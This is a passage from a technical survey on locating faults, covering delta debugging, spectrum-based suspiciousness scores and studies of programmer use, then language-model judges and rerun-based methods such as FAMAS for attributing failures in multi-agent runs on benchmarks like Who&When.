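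Roehm, Nosovic and Bruegge (2015), in *Automated Extraction of Failure Reproduction Steps from User Interaction Traces*, tried this on 20 recordings of five participants, who were asked to find four bugs planted in a mail program. A commercial tool replayed shortened versions of each recording to see whether the failure still occurred.

Only five of the 20 recordings could be replayed without changes. The researchers repaired another 14 by hand, for instance by deleting window-resizing events or adding clicks that the tool had missed. One recording never worked. Delta debugging reduced 18 of the 19 replayable recordings to the shortest sequence that caused the failure. In the remaining case, it cut 310 interactions to roughly twice the seven needed. That sequence was still 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single interaction made the failure disappear.

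The searches took between 4 minutes and more than 9 hours, mostly because each replay was slow to start. Agent runs can be slow to repeat too, and their steps depend on one another even more than a user's clicks do. A recorded click stays the same when an earlier click is deleted, even if its target button is no longer on the screen. An agent that continues freely after a step is deleted may choose entirely different actions, while one made to repeat its old actions may be responding to information it never received.

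When Roehm and colleagues had several recordings of the same failure, they first extracted the sequence of interactions common to all of them and then applied delta debugging to that sequence. The extraction took seconds and removed 93% of the unnecessary interactions. For the 310-interaction recording, this approach reduced the time from about eight hours to under 19 minutes and produced the shortest sequence. Extraction didn't work for the bug that participants triggered by writing an overlong email, because they had done so in different ways and their recordings shared no failure-causing sequence.

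## Measured accuracy on ordinary software

Both methods work under better conditions in ordinary software than with agents, because most programs behave the same way every time they receive the same input, and researchers can check a ranking against the developers' own fix. If a method often misses the fault in these programs, there is little reason to expect it to do better on agent runs, which vary at random and consist largely of free text. The comparison is rough, though, because an agent run has dozens of steps and a program can have many thousands of statements.

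### How researchers measure accuracy

The older measure is the share of the code that a developer would inspect before reaching the fault, working down from the most suspicious statement. The most common version, the EXAM score, is the fault's rank divided by the number of statements, so a fault ranked 20th out of 500 has a score of 0.04. Some studies instead report the share of the code that the developer can skip.

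A low share can still mean a lot of reading, since 1% of 100,000 statements is 1,000. Many newer studies therefore use top-*n* accuracy, the share of faults that a method ranks among its first *n* elements, where *n* is usually 1, 5 or 10. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which 98% of practitioners would find a tool useful only if it put the fault in the first ten places. Top-*n* figures are comparable only between lists of similar length. Five random guesses would include the responsible step of a 33-step agent run 15% of the time but would almost never include the one faulty line in a 100,000-line program.

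Tied scores complicate both measures. Some studies use the average position instead of the best or worst case, so a fault that shares fourth to seventh place with three other statements ranks 5.5. When a fix changes several statements, most studies count the fault as found once a developer reaches any of them. Pearson and colleagues found that, on real faults, the DStar formula put at least one faulty statement in the top five 30% of the time, but all of them only 17% of the time.

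### Small programs with planted faults

Early studies mostly used the Siemens suite, seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Each program has more than a thousand tests and several faulty versions with one planted fault apiece. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, Jones and Harrold (2005) tested their own formula on 122 of these versions and compared it with published results for other methods. The table gives the share of faults a developer would reach after inspecting at most 1% or 10% of the program.

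| Method | Within 1% of the program | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 13.9% | 55.7% |
| Cause transitions | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| Cause transitions, with a programmer judging relevance | 5.4% | 35.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 16.5% |
| Set union | 1.8% | 5.5% |

Set union discards everything that any passing test executed and keeps what remains of one failing test. It does badly because it discards the fault if even one passing test executed it. In the museum example, it would discard the faulty search because S1 executed it and, for F1 to F4, leave only the repeated search, which is the symptom. Nearest neighbour discards only what the most similar passing test executed, so its result depends heavily on which test that is. Tarantula can still treat the fault as suspicious when some passing tests execute it.

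The figures for cause transitions come from Cleve and Zeller's own evaluation, which is the main measurement of how well delta debugging locates faults in code. The comparison with Tarantula is uneven. Cause transitions need only one passing and one failing test, while Tarantula used the whole test suite. The studies also excluded slightly different sets of faulty versions, and the other methods' scores are based on nodes in a graph of the program's dependencies instead of lines of source code. Although cause transitions used less data, they took longer, averaging from about three minutes to more than two hours per fault, depending on the program, compared with 9 to 76 seconds for Tarantula.

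Delta debugging has a better record at shrinking inputs. In the Mozilla cases described earlier, it removed 99.9% of the lines of a web page and 97% of a recorded user session. These are individual cases, however, and a developer may still have to search through a lot of code even when the input is short.

Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, used 120 of the Siemens faults to study how the number of runs affects the accuracy of a suspiciousness score. They randomly selected between 1 and 100 failed runs and between 1 and 100 successful ones, repeating each combination 50 times. Adding failed runs improved the ranking or left it unchanged, but the average gain beyond about six was marginal. Adding successful runs improved the ranking for some faults and worsened it for others, where many of the successful runs executed the faulty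 code. Beyond about 20 successful runs, adding more made little difference.

On average, a developer using Ochiai still had to inspect about 20% of the code blocks, or between 4 and 25 blocks in these programs. The result was nearly as good when only 1% of the runs that executed the fault failed, provided there were many runs to compare.

Collecting six failed runs and 20 successful ones is practical for many agent tasks, but these numbers may not apply to reruns of a single task, which differ only by chance.

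Suspiciousness scores did at least as well on *space*, a larger program with 6,218 lines of executable code. Jones and Harrold found the fault within 1% of the code (about 62 lines) in 40% of its faulty versions, and within 10% in 87%. In *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009) tested 162 faulty versions of *space* and the Siemens programs, and could rule out more than 80% of the code blocks on average. They also applied the method to the control software of a line of LCD televisions.

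### Real faults in larger programs

Planted faults were a poor guide to which technique works best on real ones. Pearson and colleagues tested this with Defects4J, a collection of real faults from open-source Java projects, each with the developers' tests and fix. The creators of Defects4J used delta debugging, among other tools, to strip unrelated changes from the fixes. For 310 real faults, Pearson and colleagues made 2,995 artificial ones by altering the statements that the real fixes had changed. They used both sets to check ten published claims that one technique is better than another.

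Seven of the ten claims held on the artificial faults, although the differences were small. None held on the real faults, where four were reversed and the other six showed no statistically significant difference.

Results changed most for mutation-based techniques, which make small alterations to each statement and record which alterations change the test results. Metallaxis had the best average EXAM score of seven techniques on artificial faults and the second worst on real ones. MUSE's average worsened from 0.08 on artificial faults to 0.21 on real ones. An artificial fault that turns `a + b` into `a - b` disappears when the technique makes the opposite alteration, so the faulty statement gets a very high suspiciousness score. Almost no real fault can be undone by a single small alteration. A collection of agent failures made by planting errors could favour replay methods for the same reason,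 if the replacement step undoes the planted error.

The choice of formula mattered little, explaining no more than 2% of the variation in EXAM scores that remained after accounting for differences between faults. On real faults, the average score was 0.040 for DStar and Ochiai, 0.043 for Tarantula and 0.048 for Op2.

Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, compared 11 techniques on 357 real faults from Defects4J. They also trained a model to combine the techniques' scores into one ranking, and tested it on faults excluded from its training data.

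| Technique | Element | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | Statement | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Metallaxis | Statement | 6% | 29% | 36% |
| Stack trace | Statement | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Predicate switching | Statement | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| All techniques combined | Statement | 20% | 47% | 57% |
| Ochiai | Method | 26% | 58% | 68% |
| All techniques combined | Method | 47% | 69% | 76% |

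Suspiciousness scores were the best single family of techniques, yet more than half of the faulty statements were outside Ochiai's top ten. Accuracy was much higher for whole methods, but a developer then has to find the fault within the method. The same trade-off arises with agents. Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the responsible step, but it leaves the developer more work.

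Predicate switching is the technique closest to changing one step of an agent's run. It repeats a failing test many times, each time reversing the outcome of a different condition in the program, and reports the conditions whose reversal makes the test pass. Even among faults located in conditions, it put only 20% in the top ten, compared with 37% for Ochiai. Zou and colleagues suggest that it does worse than the similar mutation-based techniques because it cannot rank the conditions it reports. Several different changes may make the same failing test pass, and the pass doesn't show which of them corrects the fault.

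The combination did well because its techniques succeed on different faults. A stack trace, the list of active function calls when a program crashes, is useless for most faults, but it ranked first 22% of the 90 faults that caused crashes, compared with 4% for Ochiai. Removing the suspiciousness scores from the combination reduced the number of faults ranked first from 72 to 61, and removing the mutation-based techniques reduced it to 52.

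The mutation-based techniques were also by far the slowest. Without them or predicate switching, the combination took about five minutes per fault and ranked 41% of faults in the top five. Including both raised this to 47% but took more than an hour and a half per fault.

### Whether ranked lists help programmers

Both accuracy measures assume that programmers read the list from the top and recognise the fault when they see it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested these assumptions with 34 graduate students. The students had 30 minutes for each of two faults, an easier one in a Tetris game and a harder one in NanoXML, a library for reading XML files. Some had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula, and others had only ordinary debugging tools.

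The list made no significant difference overall. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, it did help on Tetris, where those with the list took about 9 minutes on average and those without it took more than 14. It made no significant difference for this group on NanoXML, where it might have been expected to help most.

Parnin and Orso then gave ten more students lists with the faults in different positions. Moving the Tetris fault from 7th place to 35th, and the NanoXML fault from 83rd to 16th, had no significant effect. With five students in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Four students also got around the Tetris fault's worse ranking by reaching it through a third-ranked statement in the same function.

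The students often jumped around the list, looking for statements that fitted their own theories of the failure. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement, but only one of them stopped using the list at that point. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. Many students wanted to see the values of variables and an explanation of why each statement was on the list. A developer who receives only the number of a suspicious step in an agent's run is likely to want similar information.

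Xia, Bao and colleagues replied with a larger study, *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, in which 36 professional programmers each worked on four of 16 real faults from Defects4J.

| List provided | Average time for a successful fix | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in places 1 to 5 | 11 minutes | 98% |
| Fault in places 6 to 10 | 16 minutes | 94% |
| No list | 26 minutes | 77% |

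The differences in time were statistically significant, including the one between the two kinds of list. The professionals also read in order more than the students did, at least at first. Three quarters read the first five statements in order, but only a third continued to the sixth.

However, Xia and colleagues made their lists by shuffling the statements that the tests had executed and placing the fault at a random position within the chosen range, instead of using a real fault localization tool. The study therefore measures the value of a list that always has the fault in its top ten. DStar ranks the fault that high for only 39% of the real faults that Pearson and colleagues tested. Lists that miss the fault could waste time, but the study did not test them. One participant abandoned the tool because the first several statements seemed so unhelpful, although the fault was only a few places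 further down.

The two studies suggest that an accurate short list saves time, but that a list helps much less when the fault is far down it or the programmer can't tell why a statement is suspicious. Orso later worked on a more interactive approach, described in *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). The tool starts with suspiciousness scores and then uses the developer's feedback to direct the search.

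### Language models on real faults

Language models can look for faults by reading the code, without comparing runs. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports that the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, included the faulty line among its first five answers for 65% of the faults in HumanEval-Java, a set of short exercise programs. For the real projects in Defects4J, the figure was 24%.

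This is lower than Ochiai's 31% in the study by Zou and colleagues, but it does not show that suspiciousness scores are better. The models had different information and were scored differently, and the 2025 study compared them with a static code checker and a deep-learning method, not with suspiciousness scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also much weaker than current models. The drop from short exercises to real projects is more informative because the same models took both tests. Results on short, simple agent runs may likewise be a poor guide to results on long ones.

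### What limited accuracy

Some of the errors come from having too few failing tests. With only one failing test, every statement it executed has *ef* = 1 and *nf* = 0, so these statements differ only in how many passing tests executed them. All six formulas then rank them in the same order, so switching formulas doesn't help. This may help explain why the formula mattered so little on real faults, where Ochiai and Tarantula gave exactly the same EXAM score in 232 of 310 cases. Abreu and colleagues (2009) attribute the 20% of code left to inspect in one experiment to a shortage of failed runs.

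Ochiai ranks 4% of faults first and 23% in the top three, and much of that gap comes from ties between statements in the same block of code. When statements tie, Zou and colleagues use the expected position of the first faulty one. If the fault is one of five statements tied for first place, its expected position is third, so it counts towards the top three but not towards first place. Adding tests rarely gives statements in the same block different scores.

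Faults of omission, where code is missing, are harder to score fairly because the program has no wrong line to find. Zou and colleagues accept the statement immediately after the place where the developers inserted the new code. Pearson and colleagues point out that the developers could often have inserted it in several places. In one fault from the Closure compiler, a missing condition could go before, between or after two existing ones, with the same effect. They therefore worked out by hand all the places where the missing code could go, and accepted any of them. The same difficulty arises when an agent never verifies a figure, because it could have checked the figure at any of several steps before answering.

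## Language models that read the log and name a step

The usual alternative to searching a long trajectory by hand is to give it to another language model, called a judge, and ask what went wrong. A judge needs only one failed run and can read free text, so it avoids two of the main obstacles to using suspiciousness scores with agents. A statistical method is therefore worth using only if it finds the faulty step more accurately or at lower cost.

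### The Who&When benchmark

Many measurements of judges use Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams of agents. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from the remaining team, Magentic-One, and have 5 to 130 steps. All the tasks are real-world questions from the GAIA and AssistantBench test sets.

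Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the decisive error and an explanation, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures. The judge can read the whole log at once and name an agent and a step. It can read step by step, stopping at the first step it labels a mistake. Or it can do a binary search, repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contains the mistake until one step is left.

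In the museum run, the decisive error is the search at step 2, which leaves out the year. A judge reading step by step will find it only if it objects to the query before the wrong total appears. A judge doing a binary search first chooses between steps 1 to 3 and steps 4 to 6. The most obvious mistake is the division by 52 at step 5. If that mistake leads the judge to choose steps 4 to 6, it can't return to step 2.

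The table gives the 2025 results for GPT-4o. Each figure is the average of four settings: short and long logs, each with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The procedure that found the responsible agent most often found the responsible step less often than guessing would. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing an agent requires an overview of the run, while a single step is easy to miss in a long text. Giving the step-by-step judge the correct answer raised its accuracy on the short logs from 15.3% to 25.5%. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three procedures found almost none of the labelled steps.

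Reading the whole log also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per Magentic-One run, compared with 88,000 for reading step by step. The judges were unreliable on individual runs, but under all three procedures they correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to decide which agent to improve first.

### Scores in 2026

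Newer models do much better without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52% of the short logs and 36% of the long Magentic-One logs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 51% and 36%. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so one more correct answer on the Magentic-One logs would raise a model's score by almost four points.

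Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently better at this task, which is true among the small open models they tested. However, none of those models exceeded 18% on the long logs with any prompt, while the five commercial models scored between 25% and 39%.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method. With the model GLM-5.2, it named the correct step in 52.7% of the 184 logs and the correct agent in 72.3%. The model first links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. It then flags suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error from the resulting graph. In one log, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked an entry while comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. Using the links, the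 model chose step 16, which matches the human label.

With the same model, the best of the three original procedures found 31.5% of the steps, and the best other method tested found 43.5%. GPT-4o's step-by-step score from 2025 would be about 16% if averaged the same way over all 184 logs.

### Giving the judge better material

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not all of its input. Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes each agent's prompt, the history it could see and the tool results it received. In the museum run, such a record would show that the planner received only a number and never saw the page. Full records raised a judge's accuracy from 54% to 66% in naming the responsible agent and from 17% to 30% in naming the step. Most of the gain in naming the step came from the agents' inputs, since step accuracy was only 19% without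 them.

On these longer records, models named the right step more often when given the whole log at once than when given it step by step, the reverse of the 2025 result. Chen and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step prompts became too long for the models to use well.

Another approach is to narrow the search first. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the agent from the whole log and then check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) have the judge identify the part of the log that contains the failure before it looks for the step. They report that this improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 24.27%. As with binary search, a mistake in the first stage could exclude the right step from the second.

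AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of broken rules with evidence for each. It finds them by writing checks based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run itself. In the retail run with the miscounted T-shirts, one check recounts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's claim. The judge can still decide that a violation did not cause the failure.

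Barke and colleagues tested this on their 115 labelled failures. It helped most on the 29 retail runs, where the agent has a written policy and structured tools. On the 44 Magentic-One runs, adding the violations reduced step accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0%, but it helped slightly when they excluded runs longer than 50 steps. On the short incident-response runs, the judge was right 81% of the time without the checks.

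Coding agents produce longer logs, and most of the text is tool output. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, collected 102 failed coding runs averaging 52 steps. Their system hides a tool's output unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error" or "exception". The model first reads the failing test and forms an initial theory of what went wrong. The judge can then open any hidden output it needs. On average, the system hid the output of 95% of steps, and the judge opened a fifth of those.

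TrajAudit found the labelled step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best existing methods. Its accuracy fell to 34.3% without the initial theory and to 38.2% without the hiding. Wang and colleagues also checked 30 of their human labels by correcting the labelled step and letting the agent continue, and the agent succeeded every time. This supports the labels, although correcting an earlier step might also have worked.

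### Training a judge

Having people label enough failures to train a model is too expensive, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *AgenTracer*, create labelled failures automatically, either by changing steps and replaying the run or by planting faults. They used these failures to train a model with 8 billion parameters. On Who&When it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%, but both models are now well behind the best available. Wang and colleagues left AgenTracer out of their comparison because its trained parameters were not public.

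*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate, which trains a judge on criticism of its own answers. The judge first proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators, which are copies of the same model with different prompts, then review the log and the proposal. Each gives its own answer, an explanation and a confidence score, and its vote counts in proportion to that score. Xia and colleagues then fine-tune the judge on the answers and explanations. This worked better than fine-tuning it on the human labels alone, perhaps because a label contains little information about why a step was wrong.

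The table compares step accuracy with and without each method, where the study reports both figures.

| Method | Failed runs tested | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records (Chen and colleagues) | 220 from TraceElephant | 17%, outputs only | 30% |
| Rule checks (Barke and colleagues) | 29 retail runs | 32.2%, same judge without checks | 54.0% |
| Hidden output and initial theory (Wang and colleagues) | 102 coding runs | 24.5%, whole log at once | 52.0% |
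| Evaluators and fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 42 short Who&When logs | 19.0%, whole log at once | 38.1% |
| Links between steps (Deng and colleagues) | 184 Who&When logs | 31.5%, binary search | 52.7% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the runs vary so much in difficulty. For example, when Deng and colleagues had GLM-5.2 read whole logs at once, it found the right step in 17.9% of the Who&When logs but 69.7% of those from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators plant the errors. Some of the gains also rest on very few runs. AgentLocate's improvement, for example, is from 8 correct answers to 16.

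### How a model arrives at a step number

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that names the wrong step still contains information about the right one. As a model reads a log, it represents each step as lists of numbers called hidden states. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of these numbers, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

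For each of the seven open models tested, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step more often than any of three prompts did, on both short and long logs. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Just before the model answers, some heads, which they call locators, often give the most weight to the faulty step. Others, called writers, have the strongest direct influence on which step number the model outputs. The researchers took the step that most locators favoured and added a signal for its number to the writers. This intervention, called grafting, also beat every prompt for all seven models, though it was usually less accurate than the probe. For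 Qwen 7B on the short logs, its accuracy was 30.2%.

These results suggest that a model can contain useful information about the faulty step that its answer leaves out. This could explain the scores for GLM-5.2 reading whole Who&When logs. Its answers were exactly right 17.9% of the time and within one step 46.7% of the time, so more than a quarter missed by one step. The model may have located the error but given the wrong step number. It may also have had a substantive reason to choose a neighbouring step, such as an agent accepting another agent's mistake there.

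However, the comparison between probes and prompts is uneven because the probe was trained on human labels, which were also used to select the locator heads, while the prompted models had no such training. A probe could learn that certain agents or phrases often appear at labelled steps without detecting the mistake. *ReCast* found that hidden states from a model's last layer separate the responsible step from the others only weakly. It instead selects more informative layers and trains a second model on them, which beat the strongest alternative by 5.65 percentage points on the short Who&When logs and 9.19 on the Magentic-One logs. Zheng and colleagues probed only small models, so their explanation may not apply to the much stronger judges now available.

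### Blaming the visible mistake

Judges tend to choose a step that is too late. When TrajAudit was wrong, 81% of its answers came after the labelled step, by an average of 14.5 steps. Depending on the underlying model, it found 19% to 26% of the mistakes made in the first fifth of a run, but 54% to 57% of those made near the middle. Chen and colleagues found a larger difference in Magentic-One, where their judge found 8% of the mistakes made in the first third of a run and 52% of those made in the last third.

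An explicit error message is easy to spot in a log, but an agent that misunderstands a task or reads the wrong row of a table may appear to be working normally. Wang and colleagues found that early mistakes are often flawed plans, and that their system tends to pick the later step where the plan first produces bad code. When the plan is wrong from the start, the log also has no earlier correct work to compare it with.

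The same tendency affects which agent is blamed. Xia and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information, because earlier mistakes first become visible in their work. These agents were also among the most common real sources of failure, so a judge can't simply ignore them.

In the museum run, a judge could easily choose the division by 52, although correcting the division alone would not make the run succeed. Suspiciousness scores can also rank a symptom above its cause, so a judge and a score that agree on a step may both be wrong.

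The opposite mistake is to blame an early error from which the agent later recovered. Reading the log step by step makes this more likely, because the judge evaluates each step without the later steps that would show whether the error mattered.

### High scores without a diagnosis

A method can also score well without working out what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, checked three newer benchmarks for accidental clues to the faulty step. In Who&When Pro's runs of the agent ALFAgent, planting an error also stopped the log from recording the agent's later reasoning. Naming the last step with recorded reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% by reading the logs.

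Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when ordinary reasoning was added after the error. Models without fine-tuning lost at most 9 points. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation scored 66% on planted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but 20% on natural failures, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. AgenTracer also learned partly from planted faults. Xu and Gao didn't test it, but their results are a reason to check such judges on natural failures.

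The position of the labels can also be a clue. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. In most of these failures, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable, so no single step had made success impossible. The researchers instead labelled the point where it gave up, usually at the end. On the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, naming the last step did little better than chance.

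Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that uses only a step's position. Several published judges still clearly outperform such rules on other benchmarks. Suspiciousness scores need the same comparison, because an action that usually occurs just before an agent gives up will also be common in failed runs.

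## Scoring agent actions by their recurrence in failed reruns

A judge reads only one log, which doesn't directly show which actions the team also performs when it succeeds. Ge and colleagues therefore rerun the failed task many times and compute suspiciousness scores from all the runs. Their method, FAMAS, was the first to do this for teams of language-model agents. *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems* had already scored the agents in older kinds of multi-agent software, and 10 of the 42 formulas tested tied for the best accuracy.

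FAMAS relies on a mistake and its bad result recurring when the team repeats a task, as the inaccurate search did in the fish-bag task. The figures below come from the September 2025 version of the study. Ge, Xie and colleagues have since published the method in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Software Engineering* as *Spectrum-Based Failure Attribution for Multi-agent Systems*, again comparing it with 12 other methods.

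### From 21 logs to a ranking

1. Run the failed task 20 more times from the beginning and label each rerun as failed or successful. With the original failure, this gives 21 logs.
2. Split each log into chunks and have a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, turn every record into a triple: the agent that acted, what it did, and the state that resulted. If a web agent runs a search, the state could be a screenshot of the page it got back.
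3. Sort the triples by agent. The language model then groups each agent's triples that describe the same action and result in different words. Each group becomes one element.
4. Record which elements occur in which runs, how often they occur, and how each run ended. Record the same counts for whole agents.
5. Score the elements of the original failed run and name the one with the highest score.

FAMAS ranks only the actions agents took in the original run, so it can't trace the failure to an omission, such as an agent's failure to verify a figure.

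### The score

An element's score is the product of four factors:

*score* = *α* × *K* × (1 + *β*) × (1 + *γ*)

- *K* is the Kulczynski2 formula with adjusted counts. Ordinarily, each failed run that contains the element adds 1 to *ef*. Here, a failed run in which it occurs *f* times adds *λ*^(*f* − 1), and successful runs add to *es* in the same way. The decay setting *λ* is normally 0.9, so a run with one occurrence adds 1, a run with two adds 0.9 and a run with five adds 0.66. The count of failed runs without the element, *nf*, stays the same.
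- *α* is 1 + log(*f*₀), where *f*₀ is the number of times the element occurs in the original failed run and the base of the logarithm is 1/*λ*.
- *β* is the element's share of everything its agent did, across all 21 runs.
- *γ* is the share of the runs involving that agent in which the element occurs.

Ge and colleagues include *α* because a stuck team often repeats the same futile action, like the bad search in the fish-bag run. The decay in *K* reduces the weight of routine actions that occur many times in every run. Raw counts would favour agents that are much busier than others, so the score also includes *β* and *γ*.

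Only *K* compares failures with successes. *β* and *γ* are calculated from all the runs, regardless of outcome, and *α* from the original run alone. Ge and colleagues describe a high *β* as a sign of an agent's core functionality, yet a high *β* raises the suspiciousness score. *γ* can also mislead when an agent rarely takes part. In their example, the file-reading agent appeared in the failed fish-bag run but in none of the four reruns shown, so every action it took has the maximum *γ* of 1 over those five runs. That includes its attempt to open a missing file, which a GPT-4o judge had wrongly blamed for the failure.

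### When repetition outweighs the outcome

With *λ* at 0.9, an action has an *α* of 1 if it occurs once in the failed run, about 7.6 if it occurs twice, and about 11.4 if it occurs three times.

The other factors cannot make up much of that difference. An action that occurs once can score at most 4, because *K* is at most 1 and 1 + *β* and 1 + *γ* are each at most 2. An action that occurs twice outranks all of these if its *K* is above 0.53. That threshold is easy to reach, since even the harmless plan in the museum runs has a Kulczynski2 score of 0.80.

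Suppose the museum planner also writes a progress note twice in every run, and the language model groups the faulty search and its repetition into one element, which occurs twice in each of F1 to F4 and once each in F5 and S1. The planner and the search subagent each perform 40 actions over the ten runs. The table shows the scores when F5 is the failure under investigation and when F1 is.

| Element | *K* | 1 + *β* | 1 + *γ* | *α* in F5 | Score in F5 | *α* in F1 | Score in F1 |
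|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Search without the year | 0.82 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Progress note | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 7.6 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 18.2 |

In F5, the progress note scores eleven times as high as the fault, and even the plan scores higher than the fault. In F1, the faulty search gets the same bonus for repetition as the note. *K* is slightly higher for the search, but *β* and *γ* are higher for the note, so the note still ranks first.

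If the planner wrote no notes, FAMAS would correctly rank the faulty search far above the plan in F1. The bonus improves the ranking when the repeated action is the mistake, but makes it worse when that action is just part of the team's routine.

### Accuracy on Who&When

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on the 184 failed runs in Who&When, rebuilding the agent teams from the benchmark's descriptions to rerun the tasks. They counted an answer as correct only if the labelled action ranked first with no ties. They compared FAMAS with 12 other methods: five standard formulas applied to the same reruns, six GPT-4o judges, some given the correct answer to the task and some not, and a random guess.

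| Method | Right agent | Right action | Right action, 126 short logs | Right action, 58 Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Ochiai | 54.3% | 21.7% | 19.8% | 25.9% |
| Kulczynski2 | 54.3% | 21.2% | 19.8% | 24.1% |
| Jaccard | 53.3% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 22.4% |
| DStar | 53.3% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 24.1% |
| Tarantula | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the answer | 35.0% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
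| GPT-4o, whole log, given the answer | 54.6% | 10.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Random guess | 23.7% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

FAMAS was the most accurate overall, but its advantage came from the Magentic-One logs. On the short logs, the step-by-step judge was slightly more accurate, and the standard formulas were barely more accurate than guessing.

Ge and colleagues attribute Tarantula's 2.2% to its dependence on successful runs, without which it can't rank actions meaningfully. Ties, which count as misses, are probably another reason. Two actions found only in the original failure both get Tarantula's maximum score, even if many reruns succeeded.

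Plain Kulczynski2 correctly identified 39 actions. Adding the special factors raised the total to 54, and ten of the 15 additional actions were in Magentic-One logs. Leaving out either *β* or *γ* alone reduced the total to 51. Leaving out the decay reduced it to 43, but that variant also lacked *α*, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, since two actions rarely have the same *β*.

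Varying *λ* doesn't separate the effects of the decay and the bonus either, because *λ* controls both. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.9 weakens the decay but increases *α* for two occurrences from 2.6 to 7.6. The number of correct actions rose from 47 to 54 over this range. Ge and colleagues also report 46 correct actions with *λ* set to 1. *α* is undefined at that value because no power of 1 equals 2, so they must have changed the score to get that figure.

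Using fewer reruns made little difference. Ge and colleagues tested this by drawing five random samples of each size from the 20 reruns and averaging the results.

| Reruns | Right agent, out of 184 | Right action, out of 184 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 101.4 | 47.6 |
| 15 | 104.6 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 106 | 54 |

With five reruns, FAMAS still found more of the labelled actions than plain Kulczynski2 did with 20. This suggests that much of its accuracy comes from repetition within the original run, which can be counted without reruns. With no reruns, *K* and *γ* would be 1 for every action and the score would reduce to 2*α*(1 + *β*), which depends only on how often the agent performed the action. Ge and colleagues did not test this version, which would be a useful baseline, like the rules based only on a step's position.

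Positional baselines matter because small gains on Who&When may not carry over to other runs. Naagarajan and Streif took the text-based method that came closest to beating positional guesses on Who&When and applied it to 143 longer traces from real agents, where it did about 8 percentage points worse than positional guesses.

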